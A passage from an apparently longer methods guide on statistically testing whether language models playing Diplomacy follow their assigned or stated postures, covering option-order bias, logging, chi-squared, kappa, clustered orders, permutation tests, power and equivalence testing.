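The names of the options and their order in the prompt can affect what a model chooses. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Six models chose between pairs of letters, such as J and F. Each prompt had 12 versions, which varied the letters, the action each letter stood for, and the order of the options.

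When the prizes gave the player who wanted a match no reason to favor either option, Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies, even after reasoning. Each option came first in half of the prompts, so the totals were even and could be mistaken for random choice. When one option carried a much larger prize, all six models nearly always chose it in that role, wherever it was listed. Listing order therefore seems to matter most when a decision is close, although in the other role Nemotron chose the first-listed option in 95.5 percent of replies across all prize settings.

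The letters used to label actions also affected which action a model chose. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than W. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a bias toward the letter A that persisted after the researchers switched the order of the options.

The sample prompt that Chan published lists "hold" first for both of Han's armies. If Claude Opus 4.6 favors first-listed options in close decisions, this order would have raised the number of holds under every posture. There is no evidence that it did, but shuffling the list would have shown whether it did.

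Researchers should shuffle the list of postures and the list of legal orders separately. If an advancing move heads the list of orders whenever "advance" heads the list of postures, a model that always picks the first item will appear to follow its posture perfectly. Long lists have too many possible arrangements to test them all, but researchers can use a Latin square, which is a set of arrangements in which each option appears once in each position. Four postures then need only four arrangements instead of all 24. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) used this method for its multiple-choice questions.

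### Failed outputs and human judgment

Some replies will contain no usable order. Foster sorted such replies into those in the wrong format, choices that were not on offer, refusals, and replies cut off at the length limit. These failures may not be spread evenly across a dataset. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 285 of Qwen3.8's 3,024 replies were cut off, nearly all of them in games where one prize was larger than the rest. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 replies were cut off. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, one commercial system failed on 1.3 percent of questions overall but on 19 of 200 questions with 60 options. A Diplomacy dataset could likewise lose data on the units with the most legal orders.

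Duffy and colleagues substitute a hold for an order that keeps failing. This is sensible for running a game, but it can distort a test of postures. Suppose a model always submits orders that match its posture, but 10 percent of its advances fail and become holds. Its agreement rate will be 90 percent under "advance" and 100 percent under "hold". The log should keep the submitted order, the reason for any failure, and the order that the game used. Reporting the failure rate separately for each posture also helps.

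A fixed field removes most of the need for human judgment, but someone still has to interpret free-text messages and older logs that lack the field. Two people should code the same sample separately, without seeing the orders, because a coder who knows that the army attacked will be tempted to read the message as aggressive. They can then compare their labels using Cohen's kappa. The raw agreement rate can be high even when kappa is too low to be reassuring, as happened with Duffy and colleagues' model judges.

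If agreement is poor, the coders should clarify their instructions and code a fresh sample. A language model can code the rest if its labels match the human ones well enough. Coding errors can matter as much as Wang's parser did. If a coder misreads one posture in five, a model that always follows its posture may seem to depart from it on up to a fifth of its turns.

Foster developed categories for the models' reasoning only after reading some of the replies, which makes the results more exploratory. Foster acknowledges this and published the codes for all 68 replies in the sample, with each reply's location in the raw data, so others can check the coding.

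### A sample log row

The log needs one row per order. This is how the row for the army in Paris might look in the example of France, if the model had chosen its stated posture from the fixed list:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Game, turn and run | Game 12, spring 1903, run 2 |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1, reasoning on |
| Given posture, as worded in the prompt | "Recommended posture: retreat" |
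| Postures, in the order listed | Ally, retreat, advance, hold |
| Stated posture | Hold |
| When the model stated it | Same call, after reasoning and before orders |
| Announcement | To Germany: the army in Paris will stay where it is |
| Unit | Army in Paris |
| Legal orders | Full list, in the order shown to the model |
| Postures the unit could have followed | All four |
| Order submitted | Paris to Burgundy |
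| Status and retries | Valid, no retries |
| Order the game used | Paris to Burgundy |
| Kind of order | Advance |
| Follows the given posture? | No |
| Follows the stated posture? | No |
| Result on the board | Army enters Burgundy |
| Mapping | Version 1, written before the first game |
| Full reply | Name of the file containing it |

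## Building the table and running the chi-squared test

Once the log has a row for every order, building a contingency table is a matter of counting. Suppose a model plays one turn in each of 200 separate Diplomacy games. It has a single army, so it submits one order, and any support it gives goes to another power. Its prompt contains the posture "attack" in 80 games, "hold" in 80 and "ally" in 40. To keep the example simple, let every move be an advance. The invented results are:

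| Posture | Move | Hold | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Hold | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Ally | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 110 | 30 | 200 |

Each turn comes from its own game because the chi-squared test assumes independent observations, which orders from a single game usually aren't.

The model appears to follow its posture a little. It moved on 37.5 percent of turns under "attack" compared with 25 percent under "hold", and it gave support on 25 percent of turns under "ally" compared with 12.5 percent under the other two. But differences of this size might be common even if posture and order were unrelated.

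### Expected counts and chi-squared

The model moved on 60 of the 200 turns, or 30 percent. If posture made no difference, we would expect it to move on about 30 percent of the 80 "attack" turns, which is 24. In general, the expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of turns, so here it is 80 × 60 / 200 = 24. In a 2013 tutorial on the test, McHugh warns against dividing the number of turns by the number of cells, which would give 22.2 turns in every cell and ignore that this model holds a lot under any posture.

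Each cell then contributes the squared difference between its observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count. For "attack" and move, that is (30 − 24)² / 24 = 1.50. Squaring keeps surpluses and shortfalls from canceling out. Dividing by the expected count puts the difference in proportion: the model gave support under "ally" 4 times more than expected and held under "attack" 4 times less than expected, but 4 is a large departure from 6 and a small one from 44. These are the expected counts, with each cell's contribution in brackets:

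| Posture | Move | Hold | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 24 (1.50) | 44 (0.36) | 12 (0.33) |
| Hold | 24 (0.67) | 44 (0.82) | 12 (0.33) |
| Ally | 12 (0.33) | 22 (0.18) | 6 (2.67) |

The nine contributions add up to chi-squared, which is 7.20. (The rounded figures add up to 7.19.)

The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which for this table are (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. If posture and order were unrelated, chi-squared would average about 4, the same as the degrees of freedom, and would be 7.20 or more about one time in eight (p = 0.126). Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation for this table.

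The same chi-squared value of 7.20 would give a different p-value in a table of another size. With two postures and two kinds of order, there is 1 degree of freedom and p would be 0.007. With the 15 degrees of freedom in Chan's Tarot test, p would be about 0.95. Adding categories leaves more room for chance differences, so a larger table needs a larger chi-squared value to reach the same p-value.

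### How strong the association is

Chi-squared grows with the number of turns as well as with the strength of the association. If we doubled every count in the table, the proportions would stay the same, but chi-squared would rise to 14.39 and p would fall to 0.006. Cramér's V corrects for the number of turns. To calculate it, we multiply the number of turns by one less than the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, divide chi-squared by the result, and take the square root. Here V is the square root of 7.20 / (200 × 2), or 0.13, and doubling the counts wouldn't change it.

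A V of 0.13 is hard to interpret on its own. In McHugh's invented example, 23 of 92 unvaccinated employees catch a form of pneumonia, compared with 5 of 92 vaccinated ones. Most people would want that vaccine, yet V is only a little over 0.25. So a V that looks low on a scale from 0 to 1 can reflect a difference that matters, particularly if most cases in every group fall into the same category.

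However, V can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero. If posture and order were unrelated, a table with these totals would typically have a V of about 0.1, which is most of our 0.13. A standard correction for this bias lowers our value to 0.09.

An interval is more informative than either figure. The default method, according to the R help page *phi*, finds the range of true strengths that are reasonably compatible with the observed chi-squared. For this table, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with anything from no association to one nearly as strong as the vaccine's. An interval containing zero is not enough to infer that there is no effect, according to documentation from the R Project. The researcher would also have to set a threshold below which an association counts as negligible, and then show that the whole interval falls below it.

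### Which cells drive a result

A chi-squared test gives one number for the whole table, so a significant result doesn't show which postures or orders were responsible. Researchers often stop there anyway. *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant* (Sharpe, 2015) looked at 13 psychology articles and found 34 chi-squared tests with more than one degree of freedom, almost all of them reported without further analysis.

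Adjusted residuals are the easiest way to go further. An adjusted residual is the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the amount by which that difference typically varies through chance. The formula for this amount is the square root of

expected count × (1 − row total / n) × (1 − column total / n).

For "ally" and support, the observed count minus the expected count is 10 − 6 = 4. The row holds 40 of the 200 turns and the column 30, so the shares of turns outside them are 0.80 and 0.85. We divide 4 by the square root of 6 × 0.80 × 0.85, which is 2.02, to get an adjusted residual of 1.98. The next largest are 1.89 for "attack" and move and 1.74 for "hold" and hold.

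The usual guideline, which Sharpe takes from the statistician Alan Agresti, is to notice residuals beyond about 2 in a small table or 3 in a large one. Looking for the largest number in the table instead can mislead, because that cell may not have the largest residual. Here the largest count, the 50 holds under "hold", has only the third-largest residual. Sharpe found a published study of clinic patients that made this mistake. It highlighted the group in which 60.6 percent of patients had commercial insurance, the highest percentage in that row, but the cell's adjusted residual was 1.9, while five other cells had residuals beyond 2.

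The 1.98 in our table is weaker evidence than it looks. With nine cells, one will often come close to 2 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of cells, raises the cutoff to about 2.77. The formula is also only an approximation. Shan and Gerstenberger (2017), in *Fisher’s exact approach for post hoc analysis of a chi-squared test*, found in simulations that it produced too many false alarms in most settings, in one case almost five times as many as intended. They recommend merging all the other rows into one and all the other columns into one, then calculating an exact p-value for the resulting 2×2 table. Before any correction for the nine cells, the exact p-value for "ally" and support is 0.08, compared with 0.048 from the approximation.

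### Association is not agreement

The calculation so far doesn't use the idea that "attack" goes with moving. If we swapped the column headings, so that the 30 moves under "attack" became 30 supports, chi-squared would still be 7.20.

To measure agreement, we need the mapping that the researcher wrote down in advance. Here "attack" calls for a move, "hold" for a hold and "ally" for support, so the matches lie on the table's diagonal: 30 + 50 + 10 = 90, or 45 percent of turns. The expected counts on the diagonal add up to 24 + 44 + 6 = 74, so we would expect 37 percent to match by chance. Cohen's kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

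(0.45 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.13.

The model has gone 13 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. (It is a coincidence that V is also 0.13.)

Kappa would be 0 for a model that always holds. On these 200 turns, its moves would match its posture 80 times, or 40 percent, which is also the rate expected by chance. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, similarly describes an imaginary observer who answers "No" every time and agrees with a colleague in 80 percent of cases, but still has a kappa of 0.

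Now take a model that always does the opposite of what its posture calls for:

| Posture | Move | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 50 |
| Hold | 50 | 0 |

Every expected count is 25, and every cell contributes 25² / 25 = 25, so chi-squared is 100. V is 1, the highest value possible. There are no matches, and kappa is −1. A researcher who reported only chi-squared and V could easily leave readers with the impression of a perfectly obedient model. (Some software applies a correction to tables of this size and would print 96.04.)

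A chi-squared test can detect an association but doesn't show its direction, as an experiment in *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) illustrates. The researchers put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which box it was and tried either to help or to mislead the other. The researchers tested whether the second agent's choice of box depended on where the reward was. For PCM-LLM, a system with a purpose-built module for reasoning about other players' beliefs, chi-squared was 28.57 in one helpful condition, where the second agent found the reward in 90 percent of trials. In a condition where the first agent was meant to deceive, the second agent went to the wrong box in 70 percent of trials. Chi-squared was again significant, at 8.87, although the association ran in the opposite direction.

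*A review of agreement measure as a subset of association measure* (Adejumo, Heumann and Toutenburg, 2004) describes agreement as a special case of association. This is true of agreement beyond chance, which requires the mix of orders to differ between postures, but not of a raw match rate. The model that always holds can have a high match rate even though its orders are the same under every posture.

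### Two tests of the same table

Kappa has its own significance test. For our 200 turns, Bland's formula gives a standard error of 0.054 if there is no agreement beyond chance. Our kappa is 2.3 times that, which gives a one-tailed p of about 0.01. The 95 percent interval for kappa runs from 0.02 to 0.24. This is fairly good evidence that the model matches its posture slightly more often than expected by chance, although the chi-squared test on the same counts gave p = 0.126.

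The two results are compatible. The chi-squared test responds to any departure from the expected counts, in any cell, so it can miss a modest pattern, while kappa responds only to departures on the diagonal. In our table, all three diagonal cells are above their expected counts and the other six are below, as we would expect from a model with a weak tendency to follow its posture.

The narrower test is better at detecting whether a model follows its posture, but the 0.01 is reliable only if the researcher chose both the mapping and the test beforehand. The narrower test would also miss a model that reliably reacts to its posture in an unexpected way. I would therefore use kappa as the main test of whether the model follows its posture, and chi-squared as the main test of whether the posture makes any difference.

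Chan's null result doesn't rule out a weak tendency to follow the cards, because the test covered 24 cells and any kind of departure from independence. Chan couldn't have run a full match count, though, because "observe" and "transform" have no matching order.

Bland notes that kappa depends on how common each category is. If a model follows "attack" and "hold" prompts nine times in ten each, kappa is 0.80 when half of the prompts say "attack", but 0.59 when only one in ten does. Two experiments with different mixes of postures can therefore produce different kappas from the same behavior, so it helps to report the match rate for each posture as well.

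### When the counts are small

The p-value for chi-squared comes from a smooth curve that approximates the real distribution, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are small. McHugh gives the usual rule that at least 80 percent of cells should have expected counts of 5 or more, and none should be below 1. The rule applies to expected counts, so an observed count of 0 is not a problem in itself. Our table meets the rule, since its smallest expected count is 6.

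Suppose instead that we had only 12 turns, and the model moved on five of the six "attack" turns and one of the six "hold" turns. Every expected count is 3. Chi-squared is 5.33, and the curve gives p = 0.02. But with so few turns, we can count the possibilities. There are 924 ways to distribute six moves among 12 turns, and 74 of them are at least as lopsided as this one, so the exact p-value is 74 / 924, or 0.08.

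Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the same row and column totals as the observed table and are at least as extreme. It works for tables larger than two by two, though some textbooks present it only for that size. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, says it is never wrong to use the test for unpaired data, even where chi-squared would do.

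When a large table has too many possibilities to count, a permutation test is the practical choice. A computer shuffles the postures, like the slips of paper earlier, and calculates chi-squared after each shuffle. *Changes in ware–decoration associations in ceramic assemblages from Wacheqsa, Chavín de Huántar* (2026), a study of ancient Peruvian pottery, used 99,999 random tables with the original totals because many of its categories were rare. The test takes seconds on an ordinary computer, so there is little reason to rely on the curve when the counts may be too small for it. If the orders come from a few long games, the computer has to shuffle postures only within each game.

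Chan's Tarot table needed a test of this sort. Han supported another state's unit in six of 299 orders (2.0 percent). Spread over six postures, those six orders give an average expected count of 1 per cell. However common each posture was, at least five of those six cells must have had expected counts below 5, and those five alone are more than 20 percent of the table. The p-value of 0.69 is so far from any threshold that an exact test would probably not change the conclusion, but the low counts would have been a serious problem if the p-value had been 0.04.

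### When the postures form a ladder

Some sets of postures have a natural order, such as "retreat", "hold" and "advance". If a model's posture is "advance", holding follows it more closely than retreating does. Neither chi-squared nor ordinary kappa accounts for this order.

Imagine two models that each play 20 turns under every posture:

| Posture | First model: retreats, holds, advances | Second model: retreats, holds, advances |
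|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 10, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 10 |
| Hold | 5, 10, 5 | 5, 10, 5 |
| Advance | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 10 |

Both models match their posture on 30 of 60 turns and have a kappa of 0.25. When the first model doesn't follow a posture of "retreat" or "advance", it holds, whereas the second makes the opposite move. Under each of these postures, the second model retreats as often as it advances.

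Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a three-step ladder, an order one step away from the posture counts as half a match, and an order two steps away counts as no match. Weighted kappa is 0.40 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. An ordinary correlation, with retreat scored as −1, hold as 0 and advance as 1, separates the models more clearly. It is 0.58 for the first and exactly 0 for the second.

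The researcher has to choose the weights before seeing the data. Quadratic weights are also possible, and they count categories one step apart as three quarters of a match. *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) counts seven versions of kappa for scales with three categories, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the report names the weights.

If the move has only two categories, such as attacked or did not attack, a good alternative is the Cochran–Armitage test for trend, which checks whether the rate of attack rises or falls steadily along the ladder. It is more powerful than the unordered test, according to MedCalc's *chi square test* page. For long numerical scales, such as Payne's escalation ladder, correlations and differences in steps work better than a table.

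None of this suits the table of 200 turns, because "ally" has no obvious place on a scale with "attack" and "hold". Assigning it one would create meaningless near misses.

### When the model always makes the same move

If the model holds on all 200 turns, the chi-squared test doesn't work. The move and support columns are empty, so their expected counts are 0, and each of their cells would contribute 0 divided by 0. Dropping those columns doesn't help, because every expected count in the remaining column equals the observed count, and there are no degrees of freedom. Shuffling doesn't help either, because every shuffle produces the same table.

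Yan and colleagues ran into this in some cooperative trials with the two smallest versions of the InternVL model. The second agent went to the same box every time, wherever the reward was, and their table marks the chi-squared test as not applicable.

If the model holds on all 200 turns, no test of association is possible, but the counts still show that it never attacked in the 80 turns when its posture was "attack". Its true rate of attack under that posture could still be as high as about 3.7 percent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of never attacking in 80 turns. The researcher should report the counts and this upper limit, because leaving the model out would hide one of the clearest cases of a posture having little or no effect.

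Most of the tests in the same study ran but found nothing significant. Yan and colleagues write that these results confirm that the choice of box was independent of the reward's location, but each test had only 50 trials. In one cooperative condition, a version of InternVL with additional training had a chi-squared of 3.67 (p = 0.055). That corresponds to a V of about 0.27, roughly as strong as the association in McHugh's vaccine example. Fifty trials were too few to establish an association of that size, but the result doesn't rule it out.

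### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to redo the analysis, so the full table of counts belongs in the report. Many published guidelines also recommend effect sizes with intervals, as Ben-Shachar and colleagues (2023), in *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum*, point out. For the 200 turns, one could write:

> In 200 independent turns (80 under "attack", 80 under "hold" and 40 under "ally"), the order matched the posture 90 times (45 percent), compared with 37 percent expected by chance (kappa = 0.13, 95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.24). We did not detect an overall association between posture and kind of order (chi-squared = 7.20, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.126; Cramér's V = 0.13, 95 percent interval 0 to 0.21).

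The researcher should add which of the two tests was the main one, and when they chose it.

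## Allowing for linked orders, rare moves and weak tests

The model in the 200-turn example had a single army. If it had three and always gave all of them the same order, the log would contain 600 orders and every count in the table would triple. The model would still have made only 200 choices, but chi-squared would rise from 7.20 to 21.6 and p would fall from 0.126 to about 0.0002, only because the test treats the copied orders as new evidence.

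### How much linked orders are worth

Orders from one turn are linked, though rarely identical, because they share a posture, a board and a memory, and the model usually plans them together. Turns from the same game are linked too, because a model that is losing ground tends to keep defending. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that researchers often analyze the turns of a conversation with a language model as if they were independent, although they can carry much less information than the same number of independent turns. The same problem arises in other fields. *Semiparametric clustered overdispersed multinomial goodness-of-fit of log-linear models* (2016) says that the ordinary test of whether gender is related to diagnosis is "in principle useless" when the psychiatric patients studied are pairs of siblings, because the siblings' outcomes are correlated.

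The intraclass correlation measures how alike the observations in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. From it we can calculate the design effect, which *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) credits to the statistician Kish:

1 + (observations per group − 1) × intraclass correlation.

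Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With three identical orders per turn, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the 600 orders count as 200 independent ones.

Even a modest correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. The effect varies a lot between tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10 percent on another reading test.

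### Choosing the unit to count

The simplest remedy is to have one row per turn. The researcher can pick one unit at random from each turn before looking at the orders, or score the turn by the share of its orders that follow the posture. The researcher can also keep every order and divide chi-squared by an average design effect. This is the Rao–Scott correction, which *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) describes. In the example, dividing 21.6 by 3 gives 7.20 again.

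Whether to count each turn as a separate trial depends on how the researcher assigned the postures. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to adjust should depend on how a study sampled its groups and assigned its treatments, and that the data alone can't settle it. If the researcher draws a new posture every turn, the turn is the natural unit for testing whether postures had an effect in those games. If one posture applies for a whole game, 20 turns under "attack" count as one trial of "attack".

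Adjusting standard errors for the largest groups available can hide real effects. In a simulation with about 100,000 observations in 100 groups, Abadie and colleagues found that adjusting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, although the smaller figure was correct. They leave data that unfold over time to later work, so their advice is only a guide for games.

Drawing conclusions about games in general does require treating the games as a sample. An easy way is to reduce each game to one number, such as the share of moves under "attack" minus the share under "hold". If posture made no difference and the games were independent, this number would be about as likely to be positive as negative. Ten games would then split nine to one or more unevenly, in either direction, only about 2 percent of the time.

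### Shuffling postures within a game

A permutation test can use every order without estimating the correlation between linked orders, as long as the shuffle keeps those orders together. The test shuffles the postures among the turns of each game, while each turn keeps all its orders. If a unit in Paris attacks with support from Marseilles, both orders therefore get the same new posture.

If we applied this shuffling to the 600 copied orders, every shuffled table would also count each order three times. The shuffled values of chi-squared would be three times larger, just like the real one, and p would return to about 0.13.

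A short game allows few arrangements of its postures. Four turns with the postures "attack", "hold", "hold" and "ally" have only 12, including the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08, and the test can never reach 0.05. Ten such games together have about 62 billion arrangements, and a random sample of them is enough for the test.

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) developed the general method for brain-imaging studies that include relatives. The method requires a shuffle to preserve the links in the data, so groups can trade places only if they have the same size and internal structure. If the researcher drew the postures at random, turns with different numbers of orders can also trade postures, because each posture was as likely to go to one turn as to another. The shuffle should copy the original draw, so if every game had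 a single posture, the computer has to shuffle postures among whole games.

This shuffle isn't valid for postures the model chose after seeing the board. A model under attack may write "hold" and hold for five turns, then write "advance" and advance for five more once the danger has passed. Shuffling breaks up those runs, so the shuffled tables vary too little and the real one looks more unusual than it is.

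### Comparing turns with similar boards

With stated postures, it is more useful to ask whether the posture predicts the move among turns with similar boards. Imagine 160 turns, again from separate games:

| Board | Stated posture | Turns | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Advance | 64 | 48 (75%) |
| Safe | Hold | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Threatened | Advance | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Threatened | Hold | 64 | 16 (25%) |

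Across all boards, the model moved on 65 percent of turns under "advance" and 35 percent under "hold" (chi-squared = 14.4, p ≈ 0.0001). But the posture makes no difference when we look only at safe boards or only at threatened ones. It predicts the move overall only because both depend on the board.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test formalizes this comparison. For each kind of board, it calculates how many moves we would expect under "advance" if posture were irrelevant. This is 64 × 60 / 80 = 48 on safe boards and 16 × 20 / 80 = 4 on threatened boards, and both match the observed counts. The test then adds up the differences between observed and expected counts, which here total zero, and compares the total with how much it would usually vary by chance.

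Another method is to calculate a separate chi-squared for each kind of board and add them up, along with their degrees of freedom. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that such tests quickly lose the ability to detect anything as the number of conditions grows. If we described each board by four features with three levels each, there would be 81 kinds of board, and 200 turns would leave fewer than three for each on average. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test handles this better because it adds the differences between observed and expected counts across boards before squaring them. However, it can miss a posture that encourages a move on some boards and discourages it on others, because those differences can cancel out.

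When several features of the board matter, a mixed model is usually more practical. This regression predicts the move from the posture and the board, with a term for each game that adjusts for its general tendency toward attack or defense. It needs a fair number of games to estimate those tendencies well. Neither method can account for a feature of the board that the researcher didn't record.

### Planning the number of turns

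Power is the probability that a test detects an association of a given size. If the true V in the 200-turn example were 0.13, a study of that size would reach p < 0.05 only about 55 percent of the time. The researcher would need about 330 turns to raise this to the usual 80 percent.

Extra units reduce the number of turns needed, but not in proportion to their number. With three orders per turn and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 180 turns, or 530 orders. With a correlation of 0.77, it would need about 280 turns. The two correlations are roughly the lowest and highest that *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found for GAIA, a test of AI agents. That study measured how alike repeated attempts at the same question were, which isn't quite the same as how alike orders in the same turn are, so a pilot run of the actual game would be a better guide.

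Rerunning the same position also gives diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, sampling each answer twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per position, new positions are usually a better use of the budget.

Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Suppose a posture cuts the probability of a hold from 0.9 to 0.6. At a temperature of zero, a model that answers with a single word would always give the more likely answer, so it would hold under both postures and the effect would disappear. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles the calculations for clustered errors, power and multiple tests.

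### Showing that an association is negligible

To show that posture hardly matters, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the smallest association that would matter, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. The test then assumes that the true association is at least that large, instead of assuming no association as usual, and the researcher can conclude that it is smaller only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

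Shishkina, Farmus and Cribbie (2018), in *Testing for a lack of relationship among categorical variables*, recommend doing this by checking that the whole interval for Cramér's V lies below the chosen limit. The 200-turn example would fail with a limit of 0.1, because its interval extends to 0.21.

Their simulations also show the problem with treating a non-significant chi-squared test as proof of no association. With 50 observations in a two-by-two table, this approach missed a real association more often than any of the equivalence tests did, but with 1,000 observations it missed one least often. This gives researchers who hope to find no association a bad incentive to run small studies.

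The limit should depend on the practical question. Shishkina and colleagues cite a trial comparing remote and face-to-face psychiatry, whose investigators consulted psychiatrists and chose a 10-point difference in admission rates as the smallest that would matter. For a posture, the limit could be the share of orders it determines. If the posture determines one order in ten and the model otherwise plays as usual, the model's attack rate will be ten percentage points higher under "attack" than under a posture that rules attacks out. A link this weak would probably be useless to someone who wants to supervise a model by reading its postures, but someone worried about a harmful instruction might not want to ignore it.

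Setting a tight limit on the departure from independence takes a lot of data. In *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, Ostrovski (2026) calculated how tight a limit different sample sizes could support if the rows and columns were independent and every cell equally common. For a three-by-three table, 200 observations would usually be enough to show only that cells typically depart from independence by less than about 28 percent, and 1,000 observations would lower that limit to about 13 percent. Ostrovski also advises caution when a category is almost empty.

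### Testing many models or postures

If a researcher tests 20 models whose postures have no effect, the chance that at least one test gives p < 0.05 is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5 percent, but it can be needlessly strict. Suppose five models have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.01, so only the first result is significant. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each significant result, so the first two are significant, and it gives the same protection. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the first four are significant, but it only limits false discoveries to about 5 percent of all discoveries on average.

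Shuffling offers another solution for the cells of a single table, one that Winkler and colleagues use for brain images. After each shuffle, we calculate the adjusted residual of every cell and keep only the largest absolute value. A residual from the unshuffled data is significant if its absolute value exceeds 95 percent of those maximums. This takes into account that the cells depend on one another.

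The correction can matter in small studies too. In Chan's test on fixed positions, the Tarot prompt changed the orders (p = 0.021), but Chan also tested the I Ching prompt. Doubling the p-value to allow for both tests gives 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### The 299 Tarot orders again

Chan published a p-value of 0.686 for the posture test but not the underlying table. With 15 degrees of freedom, that p-value corresponds to a chi-squared of about 11.9 and a V of about 0.12. Chi-squared would average 15 if posture and order were unrelated, so the association in Chan's table was slightly weaker than chance alone would produce on average, and it did not narrowly miss significance.

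Links between orders probably don't explain this, because they tend to inflate chi-squared. But they make the test weaker than one based on 299 independent orders. Han starts with two armies, so if it gave two orders per round, the orders came from about 150 rounds. In the worst case, the two orders in each round were copies, and the data are equivalent to about 150 independent orders. That seems unlikely, because chi-squared should then be halved to about 6, and chance would produce a value that low only 2 percent of the time.

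With 299 independent orders, the smallest effect the test could detect with 80 percent power is a V of 0.145. That is equivalent to 0.25 in Cohen's w, which is often used in power calculations and is the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of observations. In the worst case of 150 orders, the smallest detectable effect is a V of 0.20, or a w of 0.35.

It is easier to judge these numbers as rates. Han moved on about 20 percent of its orders. Suppose half of the rounds had postures that called for a move and half did not:

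| Share of orders the posture decides | Han's move rate in the two halves | Power, 299 independent orders | Power, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 25% and 15% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 in 5 | 30% and 10% | 80% | 43% |
| 3 in 10 | 35% and 5% | over 99% | 86% |

So the null result is good evidence that the dominant posture did not decide most of Han's choices between moving and staying put, but it does little to rule out an influence on one order in ten.

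An equivalence test on these data would be unreliable. The method used for the 200-turn table gives an interval for V from 0 to 0.11, while the formula of Shishkina and colleagues puts the upper end at 0.17. If we halve chi-squared to allow for copied orders, the first method gives an interval from 0 to 0. Having less information should widen the interval, but this method breaks down when chi-squared is unusually low.

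The power figures are also approximate, because Han so rarely supported another state's unit. A permutation test that kept each round's orders together would handle both the rare orders and the links between orders, and it would be valid because the cards were random. Chan already used 100,000 shuffles to test the table of which state won each game, because so many of its cells were small, and could run a similar test on the postures without playing new games.

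To detect an influence on one order in ten with 80 percent power, Chan's test would need about 1,200 independent orders. A single planned comparison of moves with all other orders would need about 500, because it has only 1 degree of freedom.

Those orders should come from several campaigns, because campaigns with identical prompts can differ greatly. Across four I Ching campaigns, the state of Chu broke into Qin's home territory in 40 to 100 percent of games. One campaign in which Chu did so in all ten games had looked like an effect of the I Ching. The rate rose as memories accumulated, and when Chan compared the first ten games of an I Ching campaign with the first ten of a control campaign, Chu broke through in four of the I Ching games and five of the control games.

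## Testing whether a given posture changes the move

In ordinary play, the board can influence both the posture and the move, and comparing turns with similar boards only partly solves this problem. To learn whether the posture changes the move, the researcher has to set the posture without regard to the board, as Chan did by drawing cards. This is easy when the researcher gives the model a posture, but there is no simple way to do it when the model states its own. In a live game, the researcher can draw a posture at random every turn. Each posture then appears about equally often on safe and threatened boards, and on boards that differ in ways nobody recorded.

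Using a fixed position makes the comparison more precise, because the researcher can show the model the same board, messages and list of orders many times and change only the posture. Unlike a human player, who would remember the position, a model with no stored memory starts each conversation afresh.

### What to keep the same

Each position needs at least four runs, each in its own conversation: one under "advance", one under "hold" and two under a neutral prompt.

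The neutral prompt should resemble the others in length and form. If one prompt contains the line "Recommended posture: advance" and the other has no such line, they differ in more than the posture. A better neutral line would be "Recommended posture: none this turn". *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used two baselines in a game about companies racing to develop AI, one with no sentence describing the company's executive and one with a neutral sentence of matching length. If a model plays differently under two such baselines, the extra text itself affects its play.

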